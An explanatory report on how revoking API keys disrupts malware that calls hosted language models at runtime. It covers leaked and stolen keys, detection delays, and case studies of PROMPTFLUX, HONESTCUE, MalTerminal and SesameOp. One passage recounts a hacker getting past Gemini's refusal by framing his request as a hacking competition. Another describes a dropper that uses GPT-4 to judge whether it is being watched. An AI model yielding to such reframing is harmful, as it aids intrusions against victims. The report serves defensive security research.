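# Revoking API keys to stop malware that depends on hosted language models

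## What does this malware need from a hosted model, and what does revoking its key take away?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to the text a user sends it, often with working computer code. The strongest models need far more computing power than an ordinary computer has, so most people use a hosted model, which runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Hugging Face and which customers reach over the internet. An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. To use a provider's API, a customer opens an account and creates one or more API keys. A key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to serve and bill. Anyone who copies the key can usually run up charges on the account.

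In the past few years, some malware authors have begun to write programs that send requests to a language model while running on a victim's machine. These requests are called runtime model calls. The more familiar practice is to use a chatbot to help write malware, and the provider can't affect that malware later because the finished program needs no model. A program that makes runtime calls to a hosted model still needs the provider's servers, so it needs a credential that the provider can revoke. Revoking a credential makes it permanently invalid, and the provider then refuses every request that carries it.

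Researchers have described only a handful of malware families that use models at runtime, and several are experimental. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers PROMPTFLUX, which gets rewritten versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model, and LAMEHUG (which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL), which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine to generate commands for collecting documents. It also covers QUIETVAULT, a credential thief that uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine. According to Google, HONESTCUE gets code from Gemini that downloads and runs further malware. According to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*, MalTerminal fetches ransomware code from OpenAI's GPT-4. PromptLock, an academic proof of concept, uses a model run locally. The 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* examines PROMPTSPY, an Android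 program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. SesameOp differs from the others because it uses OpenAI's API as a command-and-control channel, the connection through which an attacker sends instructions and updates to installed malware.

### One runtime model call, step by step

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed a dropper, a small program that installs a larger one, in this case an attack tool called Sliver. Before installing anything, the dropper uses GPT-4 to judge whether the machine looks safe for the attacker or whether somebody may be watching.

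1. The dropper collects facts about the machine, among them its name, its running programs, its network details and how long it has been switched on.
2. It puts these facts into a prompt, the text that the model will answer, together with fixed instructions from the malware's author.
3. It attaches an API key and sends the request. In the format that most providers now accept, Akamai explains, a request has a header with the key, the name of the model and the messages for the model to answer.
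4. The provider looks up the key, finds the account behind it, checks that the account may make the request, and passes the messages to the named model. The account's owner pays for the use.
5. The model writes its answer, here a yes or no with a confidence figure and a reason.
6. The dropper reads the answer. On a yes it launches Sliver; on a no it tries again later.

In one log that Unit 42 published, the model answered no four seconds after the query, because the dropper had supplied too little information for a verdict. The model also answered no to a later query, because it found a monitoring program in the list.

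Revoking a key stops the model from answering the malware, but it changes nothing on the victim's machine. The dropper stays installed, and the attacker keeps whatever other access he has. How much the loss matters depends on what the program did with the model's answers. Revocation would take away almost nothing from another program Unit 42 examined, an information stealer that calls an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. It uses the model for four purposes, none of which helps it steal anything. Its author wrote in default values for some calls in case they failed, such as a two-second pause where the model would have chosen the length. Unit 42 calls this use of a model "AI theater".

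### Five ways for a provider to refuse

A provider has several means of stopping a request between its arrival and the answer, and they fail in different ways.

| Measure | What the provider refuses | What still works for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of one key | Every request that carries the key | Any other key on the same account |
| Account suspension | Every request from any of the account's keys | Other accounts |
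| Rate limit | Requests beyond a set number in a given time | Slower use of the same key |
| Retirement of a model or endpoint (the address that receives requests) | Every customer's requests to the retired model or address | The same key with a newer model or address |
| The model's own refusal | Requests that the model or a filter treats as harmful | The same key with different wording |

Public reports often don't distinguish between revoking a key and suspending an account. After analysing PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, Google wrote that it had disabled the "assets" associated with the activity, which could mean a key, a project (Google's container for a customer's keys and services) or an entire account. The difference matters when the attacker controls the account, because they can replace a revoked key within moments.

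Rate limits exist mainly to share out capacity. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* for the Gemini API advises programmers who hit the limit to wait briefly and retry, and malware can do the same. Most of the malware described above also needs few answers from the model. One version of PROMPTFLUX requested new code once an hour, which is too slow to hit any ordinary limit.

Retiring a model is even less targeted because it affects every customer who still uses that model, so a provider is unlikely to do it to stop one attacker. PROMPTFLUX avoided the problem by requesting the latest version of its model. eSecurity Planet reports that MalTerminal depended on an OpenAI endpoint that is now deprecated, meaning that OpenAI has marked it for withdrawal. The request format still appears to be in use, since Akamai saw 151 distinct endpoints in its customers' traffic whose exchanges all resembled it.

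The model's refusal is the only one of the five that depends on what the request contains, which makes it easier to get around by rewording the request. In a case from Google's 2025 report, Gemini declined to help a hacker, whom Google links to China, find weaknesses in a system he had broken into. When he presented the task as part of a hacking competition, Gemini helped. A revoked key fails however the request is worded. Unlike revocation, though, refusal doesn't cut off the account's owner, who is often not the attacker.

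### Whose key is it?

Revoking a key seems like a simple action against an attacker only when he opened the account himself. He is then the customer, so no innocent person loses anything when the key stops working. Only the provider is in a position to notice the misuse, unless a researcher finds the key and passes it on. Suspending the whole account is clearly better than revoking only the key, but the attacker can open another. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers linked to China trying out a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, which would let them replace suspended accounts.

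Other keys leak in public, usually because a developer left one in the code of a website or app. The developer or their employer owns the key and pays for its use. *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed credentials, found 2,863 working Google keys on the public web that could access Gemini. Many of the owners had put the keys on their sites for services such as embedded maps, following older guidance that such keys were safe to share. The keys gained access to Gemini when somebody later switched it on in the same project.

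A provider can find a leaked key before anyone misuses it by searching the same public pages that attackers search. Otherwise the owner tends to learn of the misuse from the bill. One user claimed on Reddit that a stolen Google key had cost him $82,314.44 over two days in February 2026, when he normally spent $180 a month. Revoking the key prevents further charges, but it also breaks the owner's application until he installs a new key. In *API key is leaked*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user insisted that he had never shared the key Google had blocked as leaked. To reduce the problem, Google made the Gemini API reject standard keys without restrictions from 19 June 2026, Truffle Security reports. Google also planned to replace all standard keys by September with a type that works only for Gemini by default and that it can block quickly after a leak.

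A third source is theft from a company. Using someone else's model access or cloud account without permission, usually at the owner's expense, is called LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes it as a successor to hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. The company owns the credential and is well placed to notice large-scale abuse, because it is very expensive. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) relays findings by Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant that some victims' charges passed $100,000 in a day. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly a million dollars.

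Key owners can't count on large bills like those to alert them to malware, because those bills came from the mass resale of model access. A dropper that sends a page of text and gets back a yes or no adds very little to the owner's bill, and Help Net Security mentions a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the owner's alerts. Google assessed that LAMEHUG probably ran on stolen Hugging Face credentials, and short commands of the kind it requested would not stand out on a bill either. Revoking a key can also disrupt the company's own services, since they may share it. And revoking one key may not be enough, because some of the intruders in Mandiant's cases had created extra accounts inside the victim's systems to keep their access.

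The hardest credential to deal with is one already on the infected machine, belonging to the victim or the victim's employer. Requests come from the expected computer with the expected credential, so neither the owner nor the provider has much reason to suspect them. QUIETVAULT works this way, through the victim's own AI tools. The credential can also be something other than an API key. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* covers session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in, which thieves collect from infected machines and sell. A buyer can often reuse one without logging in. Revoking an API key doesn't end a stolen session, which the provider has to end separately. In either case, the victim loses access, and the malware can use the next victim's credential.

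Malware may also reach the provider through a gateway, a server that takes model requests from many users and forwards them under its own pool of keys or accounts. Companies use gateways for ordinary purposes such as managing several providers in one place, but criminals also run them to "proxy, aggregate and resell" stolen access, according to Google, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Malware that uses a gateway carries only a gateway-issued credential, which the provider cannot revoke. The provider sees many users' traffic mixed together under each pooled key, and if it revokes one key, the gateway can switch to another.

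### Why the dependence is a weakness, and why some doubt it

A malware author could avoid depending on a provider by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. However, Unit 42 found that attackers still have serious trouble getting such models to run on victims' machines. Malware that uses an open-weight model also still depends on a provider if someone else hosts the model. LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder, which is freely downloadable, but reached it through Hugging Face's servers and so still needed a credential.

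This dependence helps defenders because malware has to be able to read its own key, and an analyst who captures a copy can generally read it too. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne, describes a fundamental flaw in much of this malware: its keys and prompts are hardcoded, or written directly into the file. If every copy of the program carries the same key, the provider can cut off all of them at once without finding or accessing the infected machines. Defenders can rarely do that with ordinary malware, which they have to remove from one computer after another. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* also says that built-in keys make the malware fragile, but warns that SentinelOne's search found more than 7,000 files with embedded keys, most of them harmless programs whose developers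 had leaked their own keys. An embedded key is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious, and a provider that revoked every key it found would mostly cut off its own customers.

The opposing view is that attackers can replace a revoked key easily and cheaply. Leaked keys are available on public websites, automated tools register new accounts, and a reseller called Jet Night offers supposedly unlimited use of the best models for about $60 a month, less than a comparable legitimate subscription. Many providers and gateways accept nearly the same request format, so switching suppliers takes little reprogramming. PROMPTSPY's operators can send a new Gemini key to installed copies through the command-and-control channel, and Google Threat Intelligence Group takes this as a sign that the malware's developers expected defenders to block the old one.

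All of that shows that attackers can get another key cheaply, but not that they can get it into malware already deployed, which is the real disagreement between the two views. A program with a hardcoded key and no way to receive updates permanently loses access to its model when the key is revoked, however many other keys its author has, while PROMPTSPY loses access only until its operator notices and sends a replacement. Revocation seems to hurt even Jet Night, a business built on collecting keys. It has announced several outages, which Google thinks probably happened because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys, though it has continued to sell subscriptions.

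## How is a misused key found, and how long does it keep working?

A provider can revoke a key only after someone identifies it. An analyst may find it by taking the malware apart, software may find it by searching public code for credentials, the provider may spot it in its own traffic records, or the owner may notice the misuse on a bill. These methods find different keys, and some take far longer than others.

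### Keys in malware samples

In 2025, SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal for files containing API keys. People upload suspicious files to VirusTotal so that many antivirus products can check them. Providers issue keys in recognizable formats, some with a marker that identifies the company, so a researcher can write a search rule that matches any key from a given provider. In *LLM Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte describes one rule that covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro counted over 6,000 different keys in the 7,000-odd files the search found. Since there were nearly as many keys as files, the keys probably came from many unrelated programs rather than many copies of a few.

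To separate the malware from developers' accidental leaks, the researchers searched again, this time for prompts, which show what a program uses the model for. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, they extracted the prompts from program files and used a lightweight language model to assess the intent behind them. This turned up MalTerminal and many other attack tools. But a malicious-looking prompt doesn't prove that a criminal wrote it. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed MalTerminal, which could be a proof of concept or a tool for security testers.

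Security Affairs describes the leaks as "mostly non-malicious", which isn't a precise rate. If 1% of the 6,000 keys had come from malware, to use an invented figure, a provider that automatically revoked all of them would have disabled about 60 malicious keys and up to 5,940 that belonged to customers who had only been careless.

Those 5,940 count as mistakes only if the provider is trying to identify malware authors. The keys were in files that other VirusTotal users could download, so any of them might have been misused next, and a provider that revokes keys because strangers can read them would nearly always be right. Finding a key in a file is therefore a good enough reason to revoke it and tell the owner. Suspending the account needs some evidence of intent, such as the prompt, because a provider that assumed the owners were malware authors would nearly always be wrong.

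Revoking a key can still break applications that people rely on. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* mentions that a provider might delay invalidating a key if a live product uses it. Amazon told Consumer Reports that it notifies affected customers and, where necessary, applies "quarantine policies" meant to reduce the risk without disrupting their systems. Waiting is harder to defend when the key turns up in a malicious program, because somebody has already built an attack around it.

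Analysts also can't read a key from malware until they have a sample of it. Malware aimed at a handful of victims may run for a long time before anyone uploads a copy, if anyone ever does. Nobody seems to have measured that delay for malware that calls a language model.

### Scanning public code

Scanners look for leaked keys whether or not anyone has misused them. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, runs a program called Secret Scanning. When it finds a credential in a public repository (a project's collection of code), GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the company that issued the credential, which can then revoke it. Another GitHub feature, Push Protection, catches some of the most common credentials before they become public.

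KeyDrop, a project that security researcher Silas Cutler started, searches the whole internet in a similar way. By September 2025 it had found 103 different OpenAI keys a total of 4,700 times. Google, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe work with KeyDrop to receive its reports automatically, according to Consumer Reports. OpenAI also has a public form that accepts anonymous reports. Amazon and Microsoft had no automated channel, so researchers had to send emails or use a web portal, which is slow for both sides when there are hundreds of keys.

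Providers respond to reports differently. Google seems to block many exposed Gemini keys without waiting for the owner. The blogger Anand had an AI coding agent search about 5,000 students' GitHub accounts, and when the search was 15% complete he tried the Gemini keys it had found. Google refused most of them, with a message that the key had been reported as leaked. This test was small and informal, but it fits what Google told Truffle Security (2026). In December 2025, Google confirmed that it had an internal system for discovering leaked keys and was starting to cut exposed keys off from Gemini. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. An unofficial reply in *Les clés API disparaissent* ("the API keys are disappearing"), a thread on OpenAI's forum, says that OpenAI regularly scans for leaks by agreement with several services.

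Keys from up-and-coming AI companies are much more likely to get past Push Protection, because GitHub needs time to add new providers, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells scanning software, found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in 2025. It found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in total that year, 81% more than in 2024. Some of that rise may come from better detection, since GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that such a count also depends on how the company defines a secret and handles duplicates, and that a detected credential may never have worked for an attacker.

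Scanning also misses many places where keys leak. In *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys*, ramimac published an Amazon key on GitLab, a smaller rival of GitHub, and after a week neither GitLab nor Amazon had reacted. Websites are a larger gap. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about 10 million sites as a visitor's browser loads them and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. Most of the credentials were in JavaScript, the code that runs in the browser, and 62% of those were in files that developers' tools had assembled just before publication. A scanner that reads only the original source code would miss them.

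AI applications also leak credentials. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) identified 2,934 different credentials in the source code of 3,209 apps on Hugging Face, where people publish small apps built around models. Another 138 apps wrote sensitive credentials such as OpenAI keys into their logs. One user had published the same OpenAI key in three apps, so taking down one would have left the key exposed in the other two.

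Scanning helps mostly before any malware is running, although it sometimes catches a key that malware already uses. It can't find a key that an attacker created on his own account or took from a company's private systems, unless he carelessly publishes it.

### Traffic and bills

For those keys, either the provider has to notice something in its traffic or the owner has to notice unusual use, which can take weeks. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports tracking several hackers whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. During several break-ins they stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers, and they used one of these keys for roughly three weeks. With it they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack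 on a nonprofit. One of them also used it to work on his shop for stolen payment cards.

Three weeks is a long time for a group that, in another break-in, went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. It may also be an underestimate for malware. The ShinyHunters suspects were asking a model for help with break-ins, which is very conspicuous misuse, while a dropper that uses a model to check whether a machine looks safe gives the provider much less to notice. But malware tends to repeat its prompts, which may make it easier to detect once the provider knows what to look for. A single case involving human operators doesn't show which effect is stronger.

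Owners can notice misuse through rising costs or usage alarms, but attackers seem to know this. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes how the security company Entro published working keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. AWS customers can use models from several developers. Before trying to run any models, one attacker checked how much the account was spending, probably to judge what it was worth, and another made nine requests to see which models it could use. Attackers then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had restricted the keys' permissions. Cabra thinks the attackers held back at first to avoid running up costs or setting off usage alarms.

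That caution makes the first requests a useful warning for an owner who records them, though they would barely show in the total cost. Auth0, a company that makes login software, warns that attackers often use stolen keys in ways that look like the customer's normal activity. It advises companies to work out their normal use first, which is easier for a business with steady traffic.

### How long each stage takes

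Key lifetime is the time from an attacker's first use of a key until the key stops working. In that time, somebody has to detect the problem and report it to someone who can act, someone has to decide to revoke the key, and the revocation has to take effect. Nobody seems to have timed the whole sequence for malware that calls a model, but researchers have timed parts of it for other keys. Most of those keys had leaked without any known misuse, so the figures show how fast people and systems respond to an exposed key. For the last step, Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long Google kept accepting keys he had deleted.

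| Stage | Measured time | Which keys |
|---|---|---|
| From public leak to first attempted misuse | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest | AWS keys that Cabra's colleagues leaked on purpose |
| Detection | More than a week | The AWS key that ramimac put on GitLab |
| Report to a security contact | About two months | An xAI key that GitGuardian found in public code |
| Decision by the provider | Less than a day | The same xAI key |
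| Decision by the provider | Three weeks | Google keys that Truffle Security reported |
| Decision by the owner | 26% revoked after two weeks, 44% after almost six months | Keys on websites whose owners Demir and colleagues contacted |
| Revocation taking effect | 16 minutes (median), nearly 23 at the longest | Google's standard keys, in Leon's trials |
| Revocation taking effect | About 1 minute | Google's newer Gemini keys, also tested by Leon |
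| From first misuse to last | Roughly three weeks | The stolen key in Anthropic's case |

The first row shows how little time a scanner has to find a leaked key, though it doesn't measure key lifetime itself. If strangers try a leaked key within 15 minutes, a provider that takes a day to revoke it is usually too late to prevent misuse but can still shorten it.

The xAI key kept working for about two months after it was found because the warning went to somebody who didn't act on it. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found a key for xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and automatically emailed the developer who had published it. His address was at xAI's domain, but GitGuardian sends hundreds of these emails and nobody there looked into this one further. About two months later, an independent researcher, Philippe Caturegli, found the same key. It still worked and gave access to models that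 xAI hadn't released. GitGuardian then spent hours looking for a security contact. xAI first replied twelve hours after the report, directing GitGuardian to a program that rewards researchers for finding flaws. A few hours later, xAI revoked the key without telling GitGuardian.

Google spent part of its three weeks deciding whether there was a problem. Truffle Security reported on 21 November 2025 that keys on public websites could reach Gemini, and four days later Google replied that the keys were meant to work this way. After Truffle Security pointed to keys on Google's own product websites, Google asked for the full list of exposed keys, and by 12 December it had begun to restrict them. A provider would presumably need less persuading about a key found in working malware, but xAI's and Google's responses both suggest that deciding to act can take longer than any technical step.

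Owners act even more slowly, if they act at all. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails about the working credentials they had found, and although more than half bounced, the emails reached 71% of the affected sites. Two weeks later, half of the exposed credentials had been removed from the web pages, but owners had revoked only about a quarter. The number of visible OpenAI keys fell by 71%, more than for any other service, yet many of the keys that owners had removed still worked for anyone who had already copied them.

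GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked when it found them in public code in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. A leaked credential that still works after the first couple of years therefore seems likely to work for another year. For credentials that leaked in 2025, the share was 77%. GitGuardian says companies leave leaked credentials in place because they have copied them into so many systems that replacing them might break something.

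These statistics cover passwords and keys of every kind, and leaked keys for models may stop working sooner. Demir and colleagues found 1,037 strings in OpenAI's format on websites. Only 181 still worked, and they explain the rest as keys that somebody had already revoked or replaced. This share isn't directly comparable with GitGuardian's, because GitGuardian followed only credentials that worked at the start, while Demir and colleagues counted every key they found, including ones that had stopped working long before. Even so, the share would be surprisingly low if most leaked OpenAI keys lasted for years. Together with Google's refusals in Anand's test, it suggests that the largest model providers cut off leaked keys much faster than companies replace their other credentials. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the providers and how much to owners who noticed the leak themselves.

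A revoked key may not stop working at once. Leon created Google keys, deleted them and kept sending three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. In the fastest of his ten trials, the deleted key kept working for nearly 8 minutes. A deletion reaches Google's servers at different times, so the key fails on some while it still works on others. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another. Meanwhile, the owner can't see whether the key still works, because Google removes it from the owner's list and says it no longer works. Leon recommends assuming that a deletion takes 30 minutes and watching the key's traffic during that time. Google first closed his report, saying it wouldn't fix the problem, then reopened it as an urgent bug on 22 May 2026.

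Leon tested keys that their owners had deleted. When Google blocks a leaked key, it may use a different mechanism with a different delay. The newer Gemini keys stop working sooner after deletion, which suggests that the problem will shrink as Google replaces the standard keys.

For malware, the delay matters mainly when the program calls its model often. A program that retries after each refusal could keep getting some answers for the whole period, while the version of PROMPTFLUX that requests new code once an hour would get at most one more. In Anthropic's case, 23 minutes is less than a thousandth of the key's three-week lifetime. A provider would shorten that lifetime far more by noticing the misuse a day earlier than by making deletion instant.

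## What happens to the malware when its key stops working?

Once a provider refuses a key, the malware using it gets an error message instead of an answer from the model. Some programs can keep working without the model. A program's use of a model is essential if the program can't do its main job without it, and auxiliary if it can. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro make a related distinction in *LABScon25 Replay* between malware that relies on a model as a core component and malware that only uses AI as a lure.

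If the effect of revoking a key depends on how essential the model is to the malware, revocation should disable malware whose main function depends on the model's answers, weaken malware that uses the model for disguise, and not affect anything the attacker has already installed or stolen. Four cases partly test this. Nobody seems to have published observations of any of these programs on a victim's machine before and after it lost its key, so most of the effects described below are inferred from how the programs work.

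### PROMPTFLUX: new disguises from Gemini

PROMPTFLUX, a dropper that Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in early June 2025, runs a decoy installer to hide its activity and tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Neither step requires a model, but the program uses its hardcoded key to get rewritten versions of its own code from Gemini. It saves the new version in the Windows Startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in.

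The rewriting is meant to evade antivirus products that recognize malicious files by their resemblance to earlier samples. If Google revokes the key, an installed copy still runs at every login, but it keeps the last version of the code it received. An antivirus company that has seen that version can keep recognizing it. Revocation therefore weakens the malware's protection against detection without removing the infection, as expected when the model's role is auxiliary.

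Google mentions only the rewritten version going into the Startup folder, so revoking the key before a copy gets its first answer from Gemini might keep that copy from surviving a restart. But Google doesn't say whether the program saves its original code when a request fails.

The version of PROMPTFLUX that requests new code every hour instructs Gemini to keep the decoy, the API key and the rewriting function in each rewrite. Copies on different machines would probably soon differ, so after a revocation defenders would face many different versions instead of one. But all of them would carry the same key, so revoking it would stop the rewriting everywhere. Antivirus companies might also be able to detect the malware by the parts that stay the same in every version.

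In another version, the author had disabled the function that installs new code, and the program apparently only wrote Gemini's answers to a log file. Revoking its key would only have ended an experiment. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX in its current state couldn't compromise a victim's network or device. Its file names suggest that the author hoped to trick a wide range of people for money, but Google reports no victims.

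Google disabled the assets behind the activity while the malware was still in development. It also used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers, which detect harmful requests. These changes may have mattered more than the lost key, because they still apply if the malware's author gets a new key, at least until the author finds a wording that gets through. Google doesn't say whose key it was, when it acted or whether the author came back.

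It is also unclear how much the disguise helped. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) argues that AI doesn't help malware evade detection, because it changes how people write the code but not what the code does when it runs. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' machines, where its products raised an alert for every one. If the same is true of PROMPTFLUX, the attacker would lose little when his key stops working.

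But Unit 42's figures don't show whether hourly rewriting works. The 12 samples belonged to five families, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of those families as calling a model while running. Its records from customers' machines end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX. Its parent company also sells the products that raised the alerts.

### HONESTCUE: a missing second stage

HONESTCUE depends more heavily on Gemini. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 account, a small program requests source code from Gemini, compiles it (turns it into something the computer can run) and runs it directly in memory. This code, the second stage of the attack, downloads the final payload, another piece of malware that the attacker has stored elsewhere, for example on the file servers of the chat service Discord.

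If the key stops working before HONESTCUE first runs on a machine, the program has no second stage to fetch the final payload, so the attack on that machine stops. If the payload has already arrived, revocation comes too late, since Google gives no sign that the payload itself needs Gemini.

HONESTCUE doesn't save the second stage to disk, so after a restart it would presumably have to request the code again, and the request would fail. This helps the victim only if the final payload can't survive a restart on its own.

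HONESTCUE's author also chose to depend on the model. Downloading a file and running it takes a few lines of code, which he could have written into the malware himself. Google thinks he probably got them from Gemini to hide them from defenders who examine a file without running it or who watch the network. A copy already on a victim's machine needs the model, but if he lost the key, he could release a new version with the code built in and would lose only the concealment.

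Relying on the model to refuse HONESTCUE's requests would be a poor substitute for revoking the key. Google thinks the malware's fixed prompt is unlikely to look malicious to anyone who doesn't know what the code is for, and a model that refused every such request would also refuse a lot of ordinary programming work.

Google thinks HONESTCUE was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group with modest technical skill. The samples differed only slightly from one another, and a single VirusTotal user uploaded them, perhaps to see whether antivirus products would catch them. One of the prompts Google published is only a request for a program that prints a greeting.

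Google doesn't say whose key HONESTCUE used or what Google did about it. In the same report, Google says it disabled the assets of seven named hacking groups, but for HONESTCUE it says only that it generally disables projects and accounts associated with bad actors. Google may have acted without reporting it, or the key may have belonged to somebody else.

The February account of HONESTCUE is more detailed than the one Google Threat Intelligence Group published in May 2026, and is the better guide. In May, Google wrote that HONESTCUE asks Gemini for ways to disguise code in VBScript, a different programming language, so that it can modify itself. If so, its use of the model would be auxiliary. But that sentence looks like a mix-up. It closely matches Google's November 2025 description of PROMPTFLUX, and a table in the May report lists HONESTCUE under payload generation, which fits the February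 account.

### MalTerminal and the old endpoint

MalTerminal can do even less without its model. According to The Hacker News, its operator first chooses between ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, and a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on it. GPT-4 then writes the code, so without a response the program has nothing malicious to run. Revoking the key wouldn't undo what GPT-4's earlier code had done, though. Encrypted files would stay encrypted, and an open reverse shell wouldn't need OpenAI because it connects to the attacker's machine.

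The opening choice suggests that MalTerminal's author expected a person at the keyboard, who would notice immediately if the key stopped working. This fits the idea that MalTerminal may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers. FalconShield, a program from the same collection, fits it too, because it uses a GPT model to judge whether a Python file is malicious and to write a report on it. If FalconShield used the same key, revoking it would have disabled a defensive tool along with the malware.

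It is unclear whether MalTerminal could still reach GPT-4. SentinelLABS reported that the endpoint the malware used was deprecated in early November 2023. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* goes further, describing the endpoint as "killed off" in late 2023.

A deprecated endpoint can keep working while the company urges its customers to move, but a closed one rejects every request, whatever the key. TechRadar was summarizing SentinelLABS's research, so its stronger wording isn't independent evidence. MalTerminal may or may not have worked after November 2023.

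If OpenAI had closed the endpoint that MalTerminal called, the malware was already useless when SentinelLABS presented it in 2025. Revoking its keys would then have protected whoever paid for them, but it would have affected the malware only if somebody had updated the address it called. TechRadar reports that the samples had hardcoded keys, but The Hacker News doesn't report whose they were, whether they still worked or whether OpenAI revoked them.

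### SesameOp, which used no model

SesameOp is the only one of the four reportedly found in a real break-in, and it did not use a language model. Microsoft (2025) discovered it in July 2025 while responding to an intrusion by attackers who had been inside a network for several months, apparently for long-term espionage. The malware used a hardcoded OpenAI key to send and receive messages through the Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants.

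The attacker left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account. SesameOp collected the message, deleted it from the account, ran the command and posted the encrypted result to the same account for the attacker to pick up. The attacker could also tell the program to wait. On the network, this traffic looked like a program using OpenAI, which is normal in many companies.

No model processed these messages, so none could refuse them, and a filter for harmful requests would have found only encrypted text. So OpenAI had to act on the key or the account. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled one key and its account, which it believed the attacker had used.

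Suspending the account did more against SesameOp than it would against PROMPTFLUX, because SesameOp's mailbox was part of the account. The malware also registered the name of each infected machine there. If OpenAI had revoked only the key, the attacker could have created another on the same account and found his messages and list of machines still in place. With the account suspended, he would have to set up a new mailbox and get a new key into every installed copy.

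Microsoft doesn't say whether the attacker opened the account. OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had used no models. An account stolen from a working developer would probably show more activity, so the attacker may well have opened this one for this purpose.

Without the account, SesameOp could no longer receive commands or return results through OpenAI, which was its only function. But disabling the account did not remove the web shells (small programs that run commands) that the attackers had installed on the victim's servers. It also did not repair the several Microsoft Visual Studio programming tools they had modified to load malicious code.

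It is less clear whether the attackers could still use the tools they had left inside the network. The web shells ran commands that other malicious programs passed on to them. Microsoft found several files, including SesameOp, that could have connected these programs to the outside world, but it doesn't say whether SesameOp was the only working connection. If it was, the attackers could no longer reach their tools. If another file also gave them a connection, they could have carried on, and could even have installed a new copy of SesameOp with a new key.

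Microsoft also does not say when OpenAI acted, how many victims there were, or whether the attackers returned. Its investigators were already working in the network, so even if the attackers did disappear, the cleanup might be the reason.

Companies might also be able to detect a surviving copy. It would presumably keep contacting OpenAI with the disabled key, and Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on a company's machines connect to OpenAI. Microsoft also said that the Assistants API was due for deprecation in August 2026. If OpenAI has since shut it down, old copies of SesameOp would fail even with a new key.

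### Essential to whom, and for how long?

SesameOp doesn't fit the original prediction. It never needed a model's answer, yet it could do nothing after it lost its key. PROMPTFLUX called its model regularly and would lose much less. It therefore seems better to ask what the provider's service did for the malware, whether or not that involved a model. PROMPTFLUX can do its main job without the service, while HONESTCUE, MalTerminal and SesameOp can't.

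A slow revocation disrupts some attacks far more than others. HONESTCUE needs one good answer on each machine, so if a provider takes three weeks to notice the misuse, revoking the key protects only the machines that HONESTCUE hasn't yet reached. SesameOp needed the account for every command, so OpenAI could end that use of its service even after the attackers had been in the network for months. PROMPTFLUX also queries the model repeatedly, but a late revocation only stops it from getting new disguises.

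Malware authors can also prepare for a refusal by including default values, as in the "AI theater" stealer. Neither Google nor Microsoft mentions such a fallback in PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE or SesameOp, but they don't report testing the programs with a key that had stopped working, so an unreported fallback could exist. If HONESTCUE had one, even a copy already on a victim's machine would no longer need the model.

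The prediction that revoking a key does not remove existing infections or recover stolen data is better supported. After revocation, PROMPTFLUX is still in the Startup folder and SesameOp's web shells are still on the servers. LAMEHUG sends the documents it collects to the attackers' server, which model providers cannot access.

SesameOp is a partial exception, because its results passed through an OpenAI account. Once OpenAI disabled the account, the attackers presumably lost any results they hadn't yet collected. OpenAI would have had trouble telling the victim what those results contained, since the malware had encrypted them.

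In the table below, the provider's actions come from published accounts, while the last two columns are mostly inferences from each program's design.

| Malware | What the provider's service did | Reported action | What stops without the key | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
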